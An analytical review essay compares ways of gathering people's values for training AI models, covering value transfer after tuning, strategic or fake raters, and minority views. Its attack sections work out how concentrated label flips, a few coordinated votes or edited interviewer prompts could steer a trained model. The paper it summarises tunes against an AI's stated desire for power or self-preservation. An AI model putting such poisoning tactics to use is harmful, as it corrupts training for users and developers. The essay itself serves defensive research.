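Repeated choices alone don't show why someone's answers changed. Keswani and colleagues found that some participants relied on fewer characteristics of the patients as the sessions went on. They may have worked out what they cared about, or they may have been tired and looking for a shortcut. A developer would want to keep the later choices in the first case and discard them in the second. The researchers call this a basic limitation of learning from choices and recommend collecting people's reasons too. This supports part of the case for written values, but not for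 any particular format.

Asking people for their reasons can change their minds. In the interviews for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025), two participants changed their view on whether a patient's dependents should count when the interviewer asked them why. Another said working hours shouldn't matter, then found themselves using hours as a sign of quality of life.

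Having people review their own answers can reveal mistakes. The annotators in *VariErr NLI* (2024) labelled how pairs of sentences relate in meaning, explained their labels, and later judged whether their own and each other's labels and explanations were valid. Many items that had seemed to have several acceptable labels ended up with one. For values, it would be safer to show people two conflicting answers without saying which came later, because people in Wu's experiment readily defended choices they had never made.

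An experiment could then separate learning from wavering. Suppose 400 people choose between two answers to the homework question, and researchers divide them into two groups of 200, each with 100 people who chose A and 100 who chose B. One group has an interview about values, the control group talks for as long about something else, and then everyone chooses again. In the control group, 15 people switch from A to B and 15 from B to A, which is how much wavering to expect without reflection. In the interview group, 40 switch from A to B and 10 from B to A. The interview produced a net movement of 30 people towards B.

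That movement could still be persuasion. It would look more like learning if it lasted a month, held up under a different wording, and appeared with interviewers who had no reason to favour B. The researchers should also run interviews that draw out the case for A. If those moved just as many people towards A, the interviewer would be deciding the result.

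## Carrying values over to new situations

The people who supply values or preferences to a developer can consider only a few questions, but the trained model will face millions of others. Edelman and colleagues argue that structured values carry over to new questions better than preferences or plain text because they record why something matters.

The argument is plausible, but thousands of preference pairs might reveal the raters' reasons even though a single pair doesn't. If people keep choosing answers about homework, sport and music that build on a child's interests, a reward model could learn that pattern and apply it to chess without anyone writing it down. So we need an experiment to find out whether stating the reason helps.

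### What a test of transfer needs

Researchers have to state beforehand how the test situations will differ from the training situations. Suppose the same people supply values cards and choices between answers, all about the boy who won't do his homework. Researchers could train one model on the cards and another on the choices, then test both on questions less and less like the original.

| Distance | Test question | What has changed |
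|---|---|---|
| None | Another parent asks about a son who avoids homework | Only the wording |
| Near | A parent asks about a daughter who has stopped practising the piano | The activity |
| Further | A manager asks about a new employee who misses deadlines | The relationship and the setting |
| Far | An AI system that runs a tutoring service has to decide whether to block a pupil's games | The model acts instead of advising |

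People would need to make new judgments of the answers at every distance. Predicting held-out choices from an existing dataset isn't enough, because those choices usually concern the same kinds of prompt as the training data. Participants in the moral graph study selected cards from other questions as often as cards from their own question, but that isn't enough either, because the system had already picked cards that resembled the participants' own.

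Researchers should also look at how far each model's score drops as the questions change. Suppose people prefer the preference-trained model's answers to an untuned model's 72 percent of the time on homework and 64 percent on the manager's question, while the card-trained model's figures are 66 and 63 percent. The card-trained model has transferred better, dropping three points instead of eight, but a developer would still do slightly better with the preference data on both questions. The card-trained model would come out ahead only if the trend continued on questions even less like homework.

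Such a test has to be large. With 1,000 judgments behind each of the four percentages, the standard error of the difference between the two losses is about

√(4 × 0.22/1000) ≈ 0.03

or three percentage points, so a five-point difference could easily be chance. For an 80 percent chance of detecting it, the researchers would need around 2,800 judgments for each percentage.

### Tuning on one value and measuring the others

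*Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, a large-scale study from October 2026, examines the related question of how tuning a model to follow one value affects its behaviour on other values.

The researchers began with 211 statements that others had extracted from Anthropic's constitution. They kept those that a single reply could show or violate and removed duplicates, leaving 66. One is "giving honest, constructive feedback on creative work", even when the user's emotional investment makes false praise tempting. Each value is a single phrase of about 10 to 25 words, so it is closer to a constitutional principle than to a values card.

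They then took 334,610 pairs of answers from six preference datasets, including HelpSteer2, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF. Qwen-3.6-27B, a language model from Alibaba, judged which answer in each pair better followed each value, or whether neither did. The researchers treated a pair as relevant to a value if the model's probabilities for the two answers differed by at least 0.5. For example, probabilities of 0.70 for answer A, 0.15 for answer B and 0.15 for neither would qualify, with a difference of 0.55. About 82 percent of pairs were relevant to at least one value. The researchers assigned each pair to no more than one value and ended up with 4,000 pairs for each of 49 values. The other 17 values had too little data.

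The "preferred" answer in training was apparently the one Qwen had picked for the value. If so, training used the datasets' prompts and answers but not the original raters' choices.

The researchers started with four base models, two from the Olmo family and two from Qwen, with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They first taught the models to follow instructions, using examples that touched on none of the 66 values. Then, for each of the 49 values, they used DPO to tune a separate copy of each model. As a second method, they trained other copies on 5,000 synthetic answers written to express each value.

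The test used 11,188 invented situations in which two values recommend different actions. A language model scored how well each tuned model's behaviour followed a value, from 0 to 1. If the score rose from a to a′, the researchers divided the change by the largest possible rise, giving (a′ − a)/(1 − a). If it fell, they divided the change by the original score, giving (a′ − a)/a. A rise from 0.60 to 0.70 therefore counts as 0.25, and a fall from 0.60 to 0.45 as −0.25.

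Models changed by an average of 0.26 to 0.42 on the value they were tuned to follow, depending on the base model and training method. This is the paper's closest evidence that a value carries over to new situations, because the researchers generated the test situations separately from the training data. But they didn't report how the models did on situations like those in training, so we can't tell how much of the effect was lost in the new ones.

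Tuning a model on one value also changed others. When the researchers tuned the eight-billion-parameter Qwen model with DPO, the intended value changed by an average of 0.33 and the others by an average of 0.18, up or down. In the worst case, tuning on one value removed 79 percent of the model's adherence to another. So a developer can't assume that a value will carry over only to the situations where people would want it.

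### Predicting which values move together

The researchers wanted to predict these side effects before training. They compared five ways of representing a value, each of which gives a measure of how similar two values are. The simplest uses a standard text-comparison program to measure how close the values' written definitions are in meaning. Another gives the same program example answers that follow each value and others that oppose it.

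The other three methods use the model's internals. A persona vector, for instance, is the average difference in a model's internal activations (the numbers it computes while processing text) between answers that follow a value and answers that oppose it. Two values count as similar if their vectors point in the same direction. The other two methods use the changes that training on such answers makes, or would make, to the model.

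Similarity between definitions had a rank correlation of only 0.05 with the actual side effects, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect match. The best methods based on activations reached 0.45. No similarity measure could have exceeded about 0.89, because similarity is the same in both directions, while tuning on honesty may affect kindness more than tuning on kindness affects honesty. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in the rankings explained, which is about 20 percent for the best methods and 79 percent for the maximum, so the best methods captured roughly a quarter of what was possible.

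The 0.05 figure shows only that a text-comparison program can't predict from two short definitions which values will move together. It isn't evidence that written values don't transfer. The researchers had also removed near-duplicates from the list, on which such a program would probably do best. The same program did substantially better when given example answers, so the examples contained information that the definitions lacked. Those examples were contrasting answers to the same prompt, which is also what a preference dataset contains, so this result slightly weakens the paper's support for written descriptions.

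Results from another model predicted side effects much better than any of the five methods. The side effects of DPO on the smaller Olmo model correlated at 0.93 with those on the larger one. With the same training method, correlations across all four base models ranged from 0.87 to 0.94. Some of this agreement probably comes from using the same training data and test situations. Getting these results from another model also takes 49 training runs, which the researchers hoped to avoid.

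When the training method differed, the correlations fell to between 0.58 and 0.69. The side effects of teaching a value therefore depended more on whether the model learned from comparisons or example answers than on which model was trained. The two methods also used different prompts, so the format of the training data may not be the only cause.

The researchers also tuned 64 copies of the smaller Qwen model, each on its own set of six values, using 2,000 pairs for each value. They inserted an answer that violated one of these values into a conversation, had the user say "Tell me more", and checked whether the model returned to its values. Models returned more reliably when their six values had similar persona vectors, with a correlation of 0.43. With only 64 models, the true figure could plausibly be from 0.2 to 0.6. Reliability had a correlation of 0.12 with similarity between the values'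 definitions, which could easily be chance. However, the researchers chose the sets to cover a wide range of persona-vector similarity, which gave that measure a better chance of showing a relationship.

The paper describes preference tuning in terms of values and uses those descriptions to study the tuning's effects. It doesn't compare models trained on people's own choices with models trained on values. Qwen-3.6-27B labelled the pairs, wrote the test situations and helped judge the results, so "following a value" mostly means following Qwen's interpretation of it.

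Someone could use the same materials to compare the two approaches directly. A group of people would agree on six values and choose the answer they prefer in each of 12,000 pairs. One model would learn from Qwen's value labels on those pairs and another from the group's choices. The group would then judge both models' responses to a sample of the new situations, without knowing which model wrote each response.

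### From survey answers to moral verdicts

In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) tested a larger change between training and use. They trained models to give different answers to a survey about values, then checked whether the models also judged everyday conflicts differently.

The survey had 594 statements about ten values, such as security, achievement and conformity, from a theory by the psychologist Shalom Schwartz. Models rated each statement from 1 to 6. To weaken a value, the researchers trained a model to rate statements about that value 1 and to keep its usual ratings for everything else. They trained a control model the same way but left all the ratings unchanged. They repeated this for three models of seven or eight billion parameters. On statements the models hadn't seen, ratings of the weakened value fell by 2.3 to 2.6 points on average,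 while other ratings moved by 0.2 to 0.6.

For the second stage, the researchers used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4o labelled the main value in each post and the verdict that someone who cared more, or less, about that value would give. In one example, the poster has just got out of debt and refuses to lend a struggling friend a large sum. A model that gives less weight to security should be more likely to blame the poster.

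Weakening a value moved the verdicts in the expected direction by an average of 5.1 points for Falcon3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 18.5 for Qwen3. These figures make the effect look larger than it is, because the scoring adds the probability gained by the expected verdict to the probability lost by the opposite one. A shift of one percentage point from the opposite verdict to the expected one therefore counts as two points. If all the movement was between these two verdicts, the models shifted by about 2.5, 5 and 9 percentage points.

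Strengthening a value had less effect, averaging 0.6, 3.6 and 2.1 points. This may be because the models already rated most values highly and had little room to raise the ratings. Strengthening is the more relevant direction for a developer who wants to add people's values to a model, but the evidence for transfer is much weaker there.

Conformity didn't transfer. Models rated its statements lower after training, but their verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction. Nie and colleagues noticed that these statements tended to be about obeying rules and showing restraint, whereas statements about other values more often described actions. They had GPT-4o rewrite the conformity statements in more active terms, and the average effect became positive in all three models. Rewriting statements about other values in less active terms weakened transfer. For Qwen3, the effect for universalism (concern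 for the welfare of all people and of nature) went from 14.6 points in the expected direction to 11.8 points in the wrong one.

So the wording of a value can matter as much as the value itself, at least in small models. The rewriting may also have changed the meaning, even though GPT-4o was instructed to preserve it. For example, actively supporting a group's rules isn't quite the same as merely obeying them.

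Nie and colleagues report that training on survey ratings beat DPO, which had average effects of 1.1, −3.6 and 0.3 points. But their DPO pairs matched survey statements with opposing statements written by a language model. No person had chosen between two answers to a question, so the result doesn't show that surveys beat ordinary preference data. The verdict labels came from GPT-4o. Two people checked 290 of them and mostly found them reasonable, but they reviewed existing labels rather than judging the posts independently.

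The researchers also tested the models in text-based games. Weakening the achievement value lowered all three models' scores, which makes sense because the instructions are to complete achievements and earn points. Weakening the power value had mixed effects. The survey statements about power mostly concerned legitimate influence and status, while the games measured power-seeking and harm. This suggests transfer is more reliable when a value means nearly the same thing in the new situation, though two values are too few to establish that.

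### How far one general principle can go

In *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023) tested whether a model could learn good behaviour from very little written guidance, in this case the idea of doing what is best for humanity. They wrote nine versions of this principle and used them to train reward models. They trained another reward model for comparison, using principles against five specific traits, including a stated desire for power or self-preservation.

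One of the general reward models learned from the same questions and answers as the specific one, so only the principles differed. For some traits, it was nearly as good as the specific model at spotting problematic statements. It did worst on the trait of insisting on a personal identity, favouring the harmless answer nearly 60 percent of the time. Some of the nine general principles also mention an AI's own interests or existential risk, so they are less general than the headline suggests.

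The most relevant result concerns ordinary harmful answers, which the training questions weren't designed to cover. Kundu and colleagues used 500 comparisons in which four crowd workers had agreed on the less harmful answer. The general reward models did better than both the specific one and a reward model trained on people's choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. This counts in favour of written principles, because the test labels came from people and should, if anything, have suited the model trained on people's choices. However, that model had also learned to reward helpfulness, which can conflict with avoiding harm, and requiring all four workers to agree removed the difficult cases.

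Only the largest reward model, with 175 billion parameters, could use the general principle to detect the subtler traits effectively. The principles were the same at every size, so the extra understanding must have come from the larger model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* notes the drawback that a model interprets a phrase like "good for humanity" using its training data, which may represent some perspectives better than others.

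Kundu and colleagues found that specific principles still gave finer control, but only later work examined individual principles in trained models. Kyrychenko and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet investigated how far a model follows a specific principle in its constitution, and their own tests found large differences between principles. The study of 66 values also examines what else changes when a model follows a principle. It reviews recent attempts to train models on documents about a specification before tuning them, so that examples of one part of the specification help them follow the rest.

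### Separating the card from its title

If a vague principle can transfer this well, a values card might also transfer because the model has already learned what the card's words mean. A model given the title "Igniting Curiosity" can probably predict most of the list beneath it, especially since GPT-4 wrote both. Klingefjord and colleagues consider relying on a model's own understanding of words such as "good" or "wise", and write, "This could work!" They object that nobody could then know the model's values, and that those values might be average or biased, but neither objection implies that the model would do worse in new situations.

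Researchers could test what the structure contributes by giving the same model different parts of a card and having people judge its answers to new questions.

| What the model receives | What it would show |
|---|---|
| No card | How well the model does without guidance |
| The title alone | How much it can supply from its knowledge of the words |
| The list under a meaningless title, such as "Value 17" | What the list contributes without the title |
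| The title with a list from another card | Whether the model follows the list or the title |
| The whole card rewritten as an ordinary paragraph | Whether the format matters once the content is the same |

Suppose people prefer answers written with a full card to answers written with no card 70 percent of the time, and prefer answers written with only the card's title 66 percent of the time. Since 50 percent would mean no benefit, the title would account for 16 points of the full card's 20-point gain. If a card with its own title but another card's list also scored 66 percent, the model would probably be ignoring the list. The substitute list should come from a card on a related subject, because a capable model might disregard an obvious mismatch, such as a list about medical advice under "Igniting Curiosity."

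The test also needs cards whose details could change the answer, since a title is likely to be enough when the list contains what anyone would expect. The three honesty cards from the moral graph paper would work well. Researchers could call all three "Honesty" and ask how to tell a friend that you have doubts about her fiancé. The first card would have the model consider how strong the evidence is, the second would have it choose words the friend won't misread and invite her view, and the third would encourage it to speak from the heart even when that feels risky. The title alone wouldn't distinguish them. If people who hold each version prefer the answer based on their own card, the lists give the model useful guidance that the title doesn't.

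The same control could work in training. Each of the 66 values has a short name and a definition. "Political reticence", for example, is defined as the model keeping its opinions on contested topics to itself while fairly discussing the evidence. A judge given only the name might favour an answer that refuses to discuss the topic. Researchers could have Qwen label the pairs once from the names and once from the definitions. If the labels nearly always matched, the definitions would add little, and the researchers would not need to train two models. If the labels often differed, they could train a model on each set and ask people which one handles new political questions better.

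## Participants who try to steer the result

The comparisons so far assume that people answer honestly and that each answer comes from a different person. If a chatbot with millions of users took its values from a public process, some people would have a reason to cheat. Advocates of structured values think their format makes this more difficult, because a list of what someone attends to is harder to fake than a click on a preferred response.

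"Cheating" covers several different problems. Some participants sincerely repeat a slogan they haven't thought about. Others exaggerate a real view to gain influence. Some participants aren't independent, because one person runs several accounts or a group agrees how to vote. Even if every participant is honest, whoever runs the process or a language model that conducts the interviews can tilt the outcome. Researchers appear to have tested very little of this.

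| Problem | Preference data | Moral graph | Public vote for Collective Constitutional AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere slogans | No test | More and less ideological participants were equally satisfied | No test |
| Strategic exaggeration | Mathematical proofs, but no experiment with people | No test | No test |
| Coordinated or fake participants | Work on training with deliberately corrupted labels | No test | No test |
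| Steering by the organiser or interviewer | No controlled test | Researchers acknowledge the risk but didn't measure it | Researchers document their choices but didn't vary them |

### Why a rater might lie

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) gives a small example in which a rater benefits from lying. To adapt it to the homework question, suppose one rater cares only about the boy's curiosity and another only about his discipline. Answer A scores 0.5 on each quality, while answer B scores 0.75 on curiosity and 0 on discipline. If both raters are honest, A's total value to them is 1 and B's is 0.75, so the developer trains the model to give A.

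Now the first rater pretends to dislike discipline as much as she likes curiosity. A appears to be worth nothing to her, so its total falls to 0.5 and B wins. She gets 0.75 instead of 0.5, and the other rater gets nothing. She could do this with preference data by picking the less disciplined answer whenever two answers did equally well on curiosity, and each choice would look like an ordinary preference.

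A rater can also exaggerate a preference by being too consistent. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, someone who slightly prefers one kind of answer, by 0.4 points, should choose it only about 60 percent of the time. If she chooses it every time, her estimated preference will be much stronger than her real one. Removing inconsistent raters, as Ghafouri and colleagues did with harm ratings, would keep her in the data and might increase her influence.

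Kleine Buening and colleagues also prove that a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad, but the proof relies on an unusual case. The liar claims the strongest preference the system allows, about something nobody cares about, and the other raters' preferences combined are only just as strong. With 101 raters, each of the other hundred would care a hundredth as much as the liar claims to. The proof also assumes a method that fits a separate reward model to each rater and then adds the models up. An ordinary reward model pools everyone's choices, which limits each rater's influence to her share of the data. But pooling doesn't remove the incentive to lie. According to earlier work that Kleine Buening and colleagues cite, a pooled model behaves like a voting system in which people can gain by ranking a strong rival to their favorite below answers they like less.

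### What a truthful rule costs

A developer could look for a rule under which raters never gain by lying. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, with k raters, any such rule can in the worst case achieve only 1/k of the possible satisfaction. They rely on a 1970s theorem about voting, which shows that with three or more possible outcomes, the only non-random rule under which voters never gain by lying is to let one fixed voter decide. Suppose nine of ten raters share a favourite answer, and the tenth likes it almost as much as her own favourite, which is worthless to the others. A rule that always follows the tenth rater gives no one a reason to lie, but it delivers only about a tenth of the satisfaction that the shared favourite would.

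Medians partly solve this problem. The developer estimates how much weight each rater gives to each quality of an answer, then takes the middle weight instead of the average. Suppose five raters' weights for discipline are −0.2, 0.1, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The average is 0.32 and the median is 0.3. If the first rater exaggerates to −2.5, the average falls to −0.14 and the model would start to avoid discipline, but the median stays at 0.3.

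The proof that this works assumes that a model can adjust each quality of its answers independently. The example with two answers breaks that assumption, because a model can only get more curiosity by accepting less discipline. Many real answers involve similar trade-offs. The method also needs a lot of data. The possible gain from lying shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons per rater, so halving the gain takes four times as many comparisons. The bound on lost quality includes a term that grows with the number of raters. If that number doubles, each rater must supply four times as many comparisons to keep the term steady.

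A median also does little against fake accounts. If someone adds three invented raters to the five above, each reporting a weight of −1 for discipline, the median falls to −0.05. Other researchers have proposed paying raters in ways that reward honesty, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider this often impractical. Their paper is entirely theoretical, so it doesn't show how often real raters lie or how well a median would work in a trained chatbot.

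Other researchers assume that an attacker has corrupted a fixed share of the labels, and look for training methods that still work. The effect depends on where the bad labels fall. Random flips weaken the pattern in the data, but the majority choice still tends to win if fewer than half the labels are wrong. An attacker who concentrates on one subject can reverse the majority there with far fewer flips. Suppose 200 of 10,000 pairs concern abortion, and raters favour one kind of answer in 140 of them. Flipping 41 of those 140 labels would reverse the majority while changing only 0.4 percent of the dataset.

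### Is a value hard to fake?

Klingefjord and colleagues criticise RLHF because someone with enough money could bribe the raters, or sway them indirectly by changing the political climate. They argue that values are "somewhat more difficult to fabricate". They say people learn what to pay attention to when following a value only by living by it regularly, so someone stirred by a speech might repeat its slogan but would struggle to invent the details of choices they never made.

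This is plausible for people who have picked up a slogan and mean no harm, and the researchers claim no more than that. It is a weak defence against deliberate fakes, even without outside help, because the interviewer supplies many of the details, as it did for the "Religious Adherence" card. Someone who can't recall living by a value may instead describe what an admired person would attend to. The interview turned few people away, since 97 percent of participants got a card. A bribed participant could also avoid having to fake a value, because voting on a story takes only a click.

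Language models weaken the argument further because they can now invent the personal details too. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* (2026) cites evidence that a model given a persona can produce survey answers that pass as genuine. Westwood (2025) tested this with an automated respondent in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*. Euronews' *AI poses ‘existential threat’ to polling, mimicking human responses almost perfectly* (2025) quotes the study's finding that such respondents can evade detection and be "trivially programmed" to bias a survey. An attacker could tell one to pose as a mother of three who learned the value of strict routines, and it would make up a story to answer every follow-up question.

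Evidence of what a model can do doesn't show what participants are doing now. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) reply that Westwood overstates the threat and conflates different risks. (One of these researchers works for Prolific, the recruitment site used in the moral graph study, and another has advised it.) The best evidence on ordinary AI help comes from *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), which matched the ChatGPT histories of 408 Prolific workers with their 712,930 study submissions. All of these workers used ChatGPT at least weekly.

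About 68 percent of these workers had used ChatGPT to help with at least one study, but only 1 percent of submissions involved it. Just 21 workers accounted for 64 percent of the assisted submissions. These figures are reassuring for research as a whole, and the rate did not increase over more than three years.

The evidence is less reassuring for interviews about values. Among the assisted submissions, 55 percent had AI help with attitudes, preferences or other personal answers, and assistance was more common in longer studies. The true rate may be higher, because about three quarters of the workers used other AI services more than once a month, and the analysis did not include those histories. Existing checks did little to deter AI use. Of the assisted submissions that had been approved or rejected, 60 came from studies whose instructions visibly prohibited AI, and the researchers running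 those studies approved and paid for all 60.

Other estimates vary widely, partly because they count different things. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), only 6 percent of German residents on Prolific said they used AI to write or select answers. *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys* cites a survey in which 34 percent said they had used AI for open-ended questions. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* reports that 45 percent of participants in a pilot study copied or pasted on a page with an open-ended question, though some may have had innocent reasons. A moral graph interview is a series of open-ended questions, so the higher figures are probably more relevant here than the 1 percent average across all kinds of study.

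Most of these people presumably wanted to finish sooner, not to change the result. But the means for an organised attack exist. In the Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots*, the researcher Litman describes social networks where people trade ways of getting into paid surveys, and posts where they buy and sell Amazon Mechanical Turk worker accounts. In Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, Natalia Pinzón, who studies the integrity of survey data, describes the challenge as broader than chatbots and points to coordinated human fraud.

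Researchers could test the claim about faking directly and cheaply by paying half of the participants to argue for a value they don't hold. Some of these participants could use a chatbot, and judges would try to tell from the transcripts who was faking. The same judges could try to spot raters paid to choose against their own preferences.

### Five votes on one edge

The moral graph's published numbers suggest that an attack might need only a few people. With three stories per participant, each of the 100 edges had at most 15 votes on average. If an edge had 10 votes for and 5 against, five more coordinated votes against it would tie the result, and without a majority there would be no edge. Nobody has tried such an attack, so this is only arithmetic from the published totals.

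Losing one edge can change which value wins. In the earlier chain from listing viewpoints to exploring options to critical thinking, removing the second edge would cut critical thinking's PageRank score from 0.47 to 0.26 and put exploring options first with 0.48. The Meaning Alignment Institute's 2023 report has a stricter rule that drops an edge if a substantial minority thinks it should point the other way. That rule would make edges even easier to remove, though harder to add.

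Five people could steer the result even though they are only 1 percent of the participants, because the system shows each participant the stories closest to their own card. Five people who submitted similar cards would probably see the same stories and could use all 15 votes on three edges. If the system assigned stories at random, those votes would be scattered over 100 edges and would rarely matter. This weakness comes from how the system assigns stories, not from the card format, and it would be fairly easy to fix.

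The attackers would also have to get into the study. Sehgal and colleagues estimate that Prolific had about 102,000 active US workers in 2026. If Prolific filled 500 places at random from a pool of that size, attackers would need around 1,000 accounts to expect five places. A process open to anyone on the internet would lack that protection. Submitting many cards should achieve little, because the system merges cards that express the same value and ranks cards by the votes on edges.

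Preference data spreads influence more evenly if the developer assigns pairs at random. Suppose 500 raters each judge 30 pairs, and two thirds of their choices on some subject favour one kind of answer. Five additional raters who always chose the other kind would reduce that share by less than one percentage point. They could do more damage if they chose what to judge, as users do when they click a thumbs-up button in a chatbot.

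### Keeping a statement out of a constitution

The public vote behind Collective Constitutional AI had a different weak point. Huang and colleagues scored each statement by estimating the share of each opinion group that agreed with it and multiplying the shares together. Polis found two groups, and the lowest-scoring statement in the constitution scored 0.723. A statement that 90 percent of each group agrees with scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, which is high enough to be included.

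The average statement received about 139 votes, of which roughly 49 would have come from the smaller group. Suppose 44 of them agreed. Six more votes against the statement in that group would lower the group's agreement to 80 percent and the statement's score to 0.72, just below the cut-off. The attackers would have to vote like the smaller group on other statements, because Polis assigns people to groups by their voting patterns. This is a hypothetical calculation, and no one has observed such an attack.

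Getting an unpopular statement in would be much harder than blocking a popular one, because the score can't be higher than the share of agreement in the less favourable group. If 45 of 90 voters in the larger group agreed with a statement, attackers would need another 90 votes in favour just to raise that group's share to 75 percent. Blocking a statement might not take many votes, since the median statement scored 0.70, close to the cut-off.

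Huang and colleagues report that requiring participants to cast 30 votes before adding a statement reduced duplicates and nonsense. The rule also slows down anyone running fake participants a little, but a simple program can click 30 times, and the rule doesn't restrict people who only want to vote. Moderation protects better, because a person can notice fifty near-identical submissions.

### Steering from the inside

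The people who moderate a vote can also steer it. The first voters saw statements that Huang and colleagues had written, and the moderators cut about three quarters of all the statements. An organiser with an agenda could reject a popular demand as "technically infeasible", or write seed statements that made one view look normal. Huang and colleagues sensibly set the moderation criteria beforehand, had three people merge similar statements independently, and published the anonymised votes so that others could recalculate the scores. But nobody reports having a second team moderate the same 1,127 submissions, which would show how much the constitution depended on the moderators.

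In the moral graph study, GPT-4 had more power to steer the result than any moderator, since it conducted the interviews, drafted the cards, chose which ones to compare and wrote the stories. A developer who changed one line of its instructions could influence all 500 participants at once, which would be much cheaper than bribing them. Klingefjord and colleagues published the prompts, so readers could spot a crude change to them, but not a bias in GPT-4 itself. They suggest replacing GPT-4's stories with participants' real accounts of how their values changed. This would reduce the model's influence, but participants could then submit invented stories for others to vote on.

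Organisers can steer preference data too, by choosing the raters, the answers and the instructions. Nvidia told its annotators to put correctness ahead of clarity, and a company could also tell them to put its own reputation first. Klingefjord and colleagues argue that an outsider who reads a preference dataset can't easily see which values lie behind each choice, but can trace every winning card back to individual participants. This helps in finding an attack afterwards, though less so if the participant was a chatbot that told a convincing story.

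### The same budget for every attacker

The arithmetic above shows where each process might fail, but not which would produce the least distorted chatbot. To find that out, researchers would have to let people attack each method with the same budget and compare the resulting chatbots.

Researchers could recruit 500 honest participants for each of three methods: choices between answers, values cards combined into a moral graph, and a public vote on statements. All participants would spend the same time on the same parenting questions, and the researchers would train the same base model on each method's result. Nine red teams, hired to break the systems, would get $5,000 each to spend on accounts, helpers or language models. The researchers would randomly assign three teams to each method so one talented team couldn't decide the comparison.

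Every team would have the same two goals. The first would be to exaggerate a view that some parents really hold, by making the model recommend taking away a child's computer. The second would be to plant advice that no honest participant had asked for, such as a referral to a particular tutoring company. A method might resist one kind of manipulation but not the other. For example, multiplying the scores in a Polis vote should work well for keeping the tutoring company out.

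The researchers should measure how much the trained model's answers to new questions change. Counting altered cards or principles would be easier, but preference data has no cards or principles to count, and the count could mislead. Removing an edge might not change the advice to parents if the next card in the ranking contains the same advice, while a single new principle could change many answers. For example, the rule against scary responses apparently led the Public model to refuse a request for a scary story.

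Each method would also need several models trained on different honest samples, without an attack, to show how much the answers normally vary. Suppose these models recommend taking the computer away in 20 percent of their answers, give or take 3 points. If the attacks raised this to 32 percent for the models trained on choices and 24 percent for those trained on cards, the card method would have better resisted attacks with that goal. The researchers should also count the honest participants whom each method's defences wrongly excluded, because a strict enough filter would stop every attack by rejecting nearly everyone.

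For each method, one more team could play a dishonest organiser. It would have no fake participants, but it could spend a week rewriting the instructions to raters, the interviewer's prompts or the seed statements. If that moved the model further than $5,000 worth of fake accounts did, developers should worry more about organisers than participants.

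## What happens to minority views when values are combined

Preference training, the Polis vote and the moral graph treat minority views differently, mostly because each uses a different rule to combine people's input. The format of the input matters less, since a developer could use the same format with a different rule, for example by holding majority votes on answers or requiring every opinion group to accept a values card. A comparison that changes both the format and the rule can't show which of them protected a minority.

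### How a 30 percent minority vanishes

Suppose 70 percent of raters prefer the homework answer that builds on the boy's interests, and 30 percent prefer fixed computer hours. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the answer about interests should lead by ln(0.7/0.3), or 0.85 points. The reward model has therefore recorded the split, though not who disagreed or why. Most of the damage comes when the developer trains the language model to score highly while staying close to its starting point. For the model that best meets this goal,

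odds after training = odds before training × exp(score gap / β)

Here β sets how strongly training keeps the model close to its starting point. If the model was equally likely to give either answer before training, a β of 1 would reproduce the 70–30 split. With a β of 0.1, a common setting, the odds would be about 4,800 to 1, and parents would almost never see the minority's answer. Real training may not go that far, but it still shifts the odds toward the majority's answer. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) discusses this problem as "preference collapse".

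*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) points out that preference pairs also don't let raters separate what they want for themselves from what they think is good for the public. Some of the 30 percent might be happy for a public chatbot to follow the majority, but the data can't show how many.

### A veto for opinion groups

Under group-aware consensus, the rule behind Collective Constitutional AI, a statement's agreement rates in the two opinion groups had to multiply to at least about 0.723. Suppose 95 percent of one group and 76 percent of the other want a chatbot to be funny, while 86 and 85 percent want it to be brief:

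- funny: 0.95 × 0.76 = 0.722
- brief: 0.86 × 0.85 = 0.731

Brevity gets in and humour just misses. If the groups are the same size, both statements have 85.5 percent support overall, and the rule favours the one with more even support. But if the group that loves humour makes up 80 percent of participants, humour has 91 percent support and brevity 86 percent, and humour still fails. (Huang and colleagues show groups of 708 and 386 people. These add up to more than their 1,002 participants, so it is unclear how large the real groups were.)

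*Community by Design* (2025) calls this rule "largely ad hoc" and describes an alternative that gives larger groups more weight, but less than in proportion to their size. With weights based on the square roots of the group sizes, the 80 percent group would count twice as much as the 20 percent group. Humour would then score 88.7 percent and brevity 85.7 percent. Another option is to rank statements by their approval in whichever group likes them least, but *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI* (2023) objects that this ignores group size and lets the least agreeable group decide.

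Group-aware consensus protects a minority only if its members are concentrated in one of the groups that Polis forms from people's voting patterns. If 10 percent of people object to a statement and are spread evenly across two groups, the statement scores 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 and passes. If the same people all belong to a group that makes up a third of participants, that group's approval falls to 70 percent, and they block the statement even if everyone else agrees with it. People with a rare disability might want the same thing from a chatbot but vote like everyone else on other subjects, and the rule would then not protect them.

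The rule also lets a group block a statement, but a group can't get its own statement included without support from the others. Participants voted on one statement that put the common good ahead of individual rights and another that put individual liberty ahead of collective welfare. Both failed for lack of support across the groups, so the constitution has no guidance on how the model should balance individual rights against the common good.

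If the researchers had ranked statements by total support instead, a majority could have filled the whole list. *Representation with Incomplete Votes* (2022) gives an example in which 51 percent of participants agree with one set of comments, 49 percent agree with another, and only the majority's comments reach the top. The paper proposes a guarantee called justified representation. Under this guarantee, with 1,002 people and 75 places on the list, any 14 people who agree on a statement would have to include at least one who agrees with something on the list.

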